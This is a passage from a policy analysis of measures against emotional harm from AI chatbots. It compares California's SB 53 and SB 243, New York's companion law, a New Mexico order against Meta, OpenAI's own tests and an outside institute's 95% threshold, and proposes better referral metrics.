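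California's SB 53, signed two weeks before SB 243, does require the largest AI developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but the companies choose the levels themselves. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, the harm would fall outside this definition even if the evidence were clear.

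Courts can go further than either kind of law. The New Mexico order against Meta in effect sets a threshold of zero for romantic chatbot conversations with minors, and Meta cannot change it on its own. An outright ban suits conduct that nobody defends, but it would be a poor fit for emotional reliance. Some users will become attached to any chatbot that is pleasant to talk to, so the practical question is how many users do.

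Set against the eight parts of a harm indicator fixed in advance, the main measures look like this:

| | Measure | Population | Baseline | Threshold | Deadline | Action | Outside checker | Revision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch-blocking promise | No | No | No | No | Before launch | Block the launch | No | No |
| OpenAI's emotional-reliance and mental-health tests | Yes | Hard prompts, not users | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
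| OpenAI's biological thresholds | Yes | Each new model | Experts' scores on some tests | Yes | Before launch | Stronger safeguards | Some outside tests | Public versions |
| Youth AI Safety Institute's tests | Yes | Test accounts | Yes | 95% | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| California's SB 243 | Number of referrals | The operator's users | First reports due in 2027 | No | For reporting only | Referrals and reminders | State office receives reports | By legislation |
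| New York's companion law | No | Users of AI companions | No | No | Every three hours, for notices | Referrals and notices | Attorney general | By legislation |

The only numerical threshold for emotional harm comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside tester with no power over ChatGPT. The Institute applies its 95% standard to five severe harms that it calls "Red Lines", and ChatGPT fell short on three of them. OpenAI never agreed to this standard and can ignore it if it accepts a bad review.

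OpenAI could combine its own promise and tests into a nearly complete indicator, but it would have to add a minimum score, let outsiders grade a sample of the answers and publish a rule for revisions. These additions would take less work than the measures it already has.

SB 243 needs more revision because a count of referrals can mislead. Suppose that 2,000 of an app's users express suicidal thoughts in a year and its software detects half of them. The company reports 1,000 referrals. If it improves detection to 90%, it will report 1,800 the next year and appear to have a growing crisis, although its users are safer. A rival with the same number of at-risk users that detects only 10% of them will report 200 and look better than either.

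A more informative figure would be the share of people needing a referral who received one. Companies can't measure this precisely from their own logs, since they don't know whom their software missed, but outsiders can estimate it with test accounts. The institute did so for ChatGPT after the August launch and got 74%. California could require such a test every year, using prompts written by clinicians that the companies don't see beforehand, and set a minimum score. It would also need to limit unnecessary referrals, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to add a hotline number to every reply.
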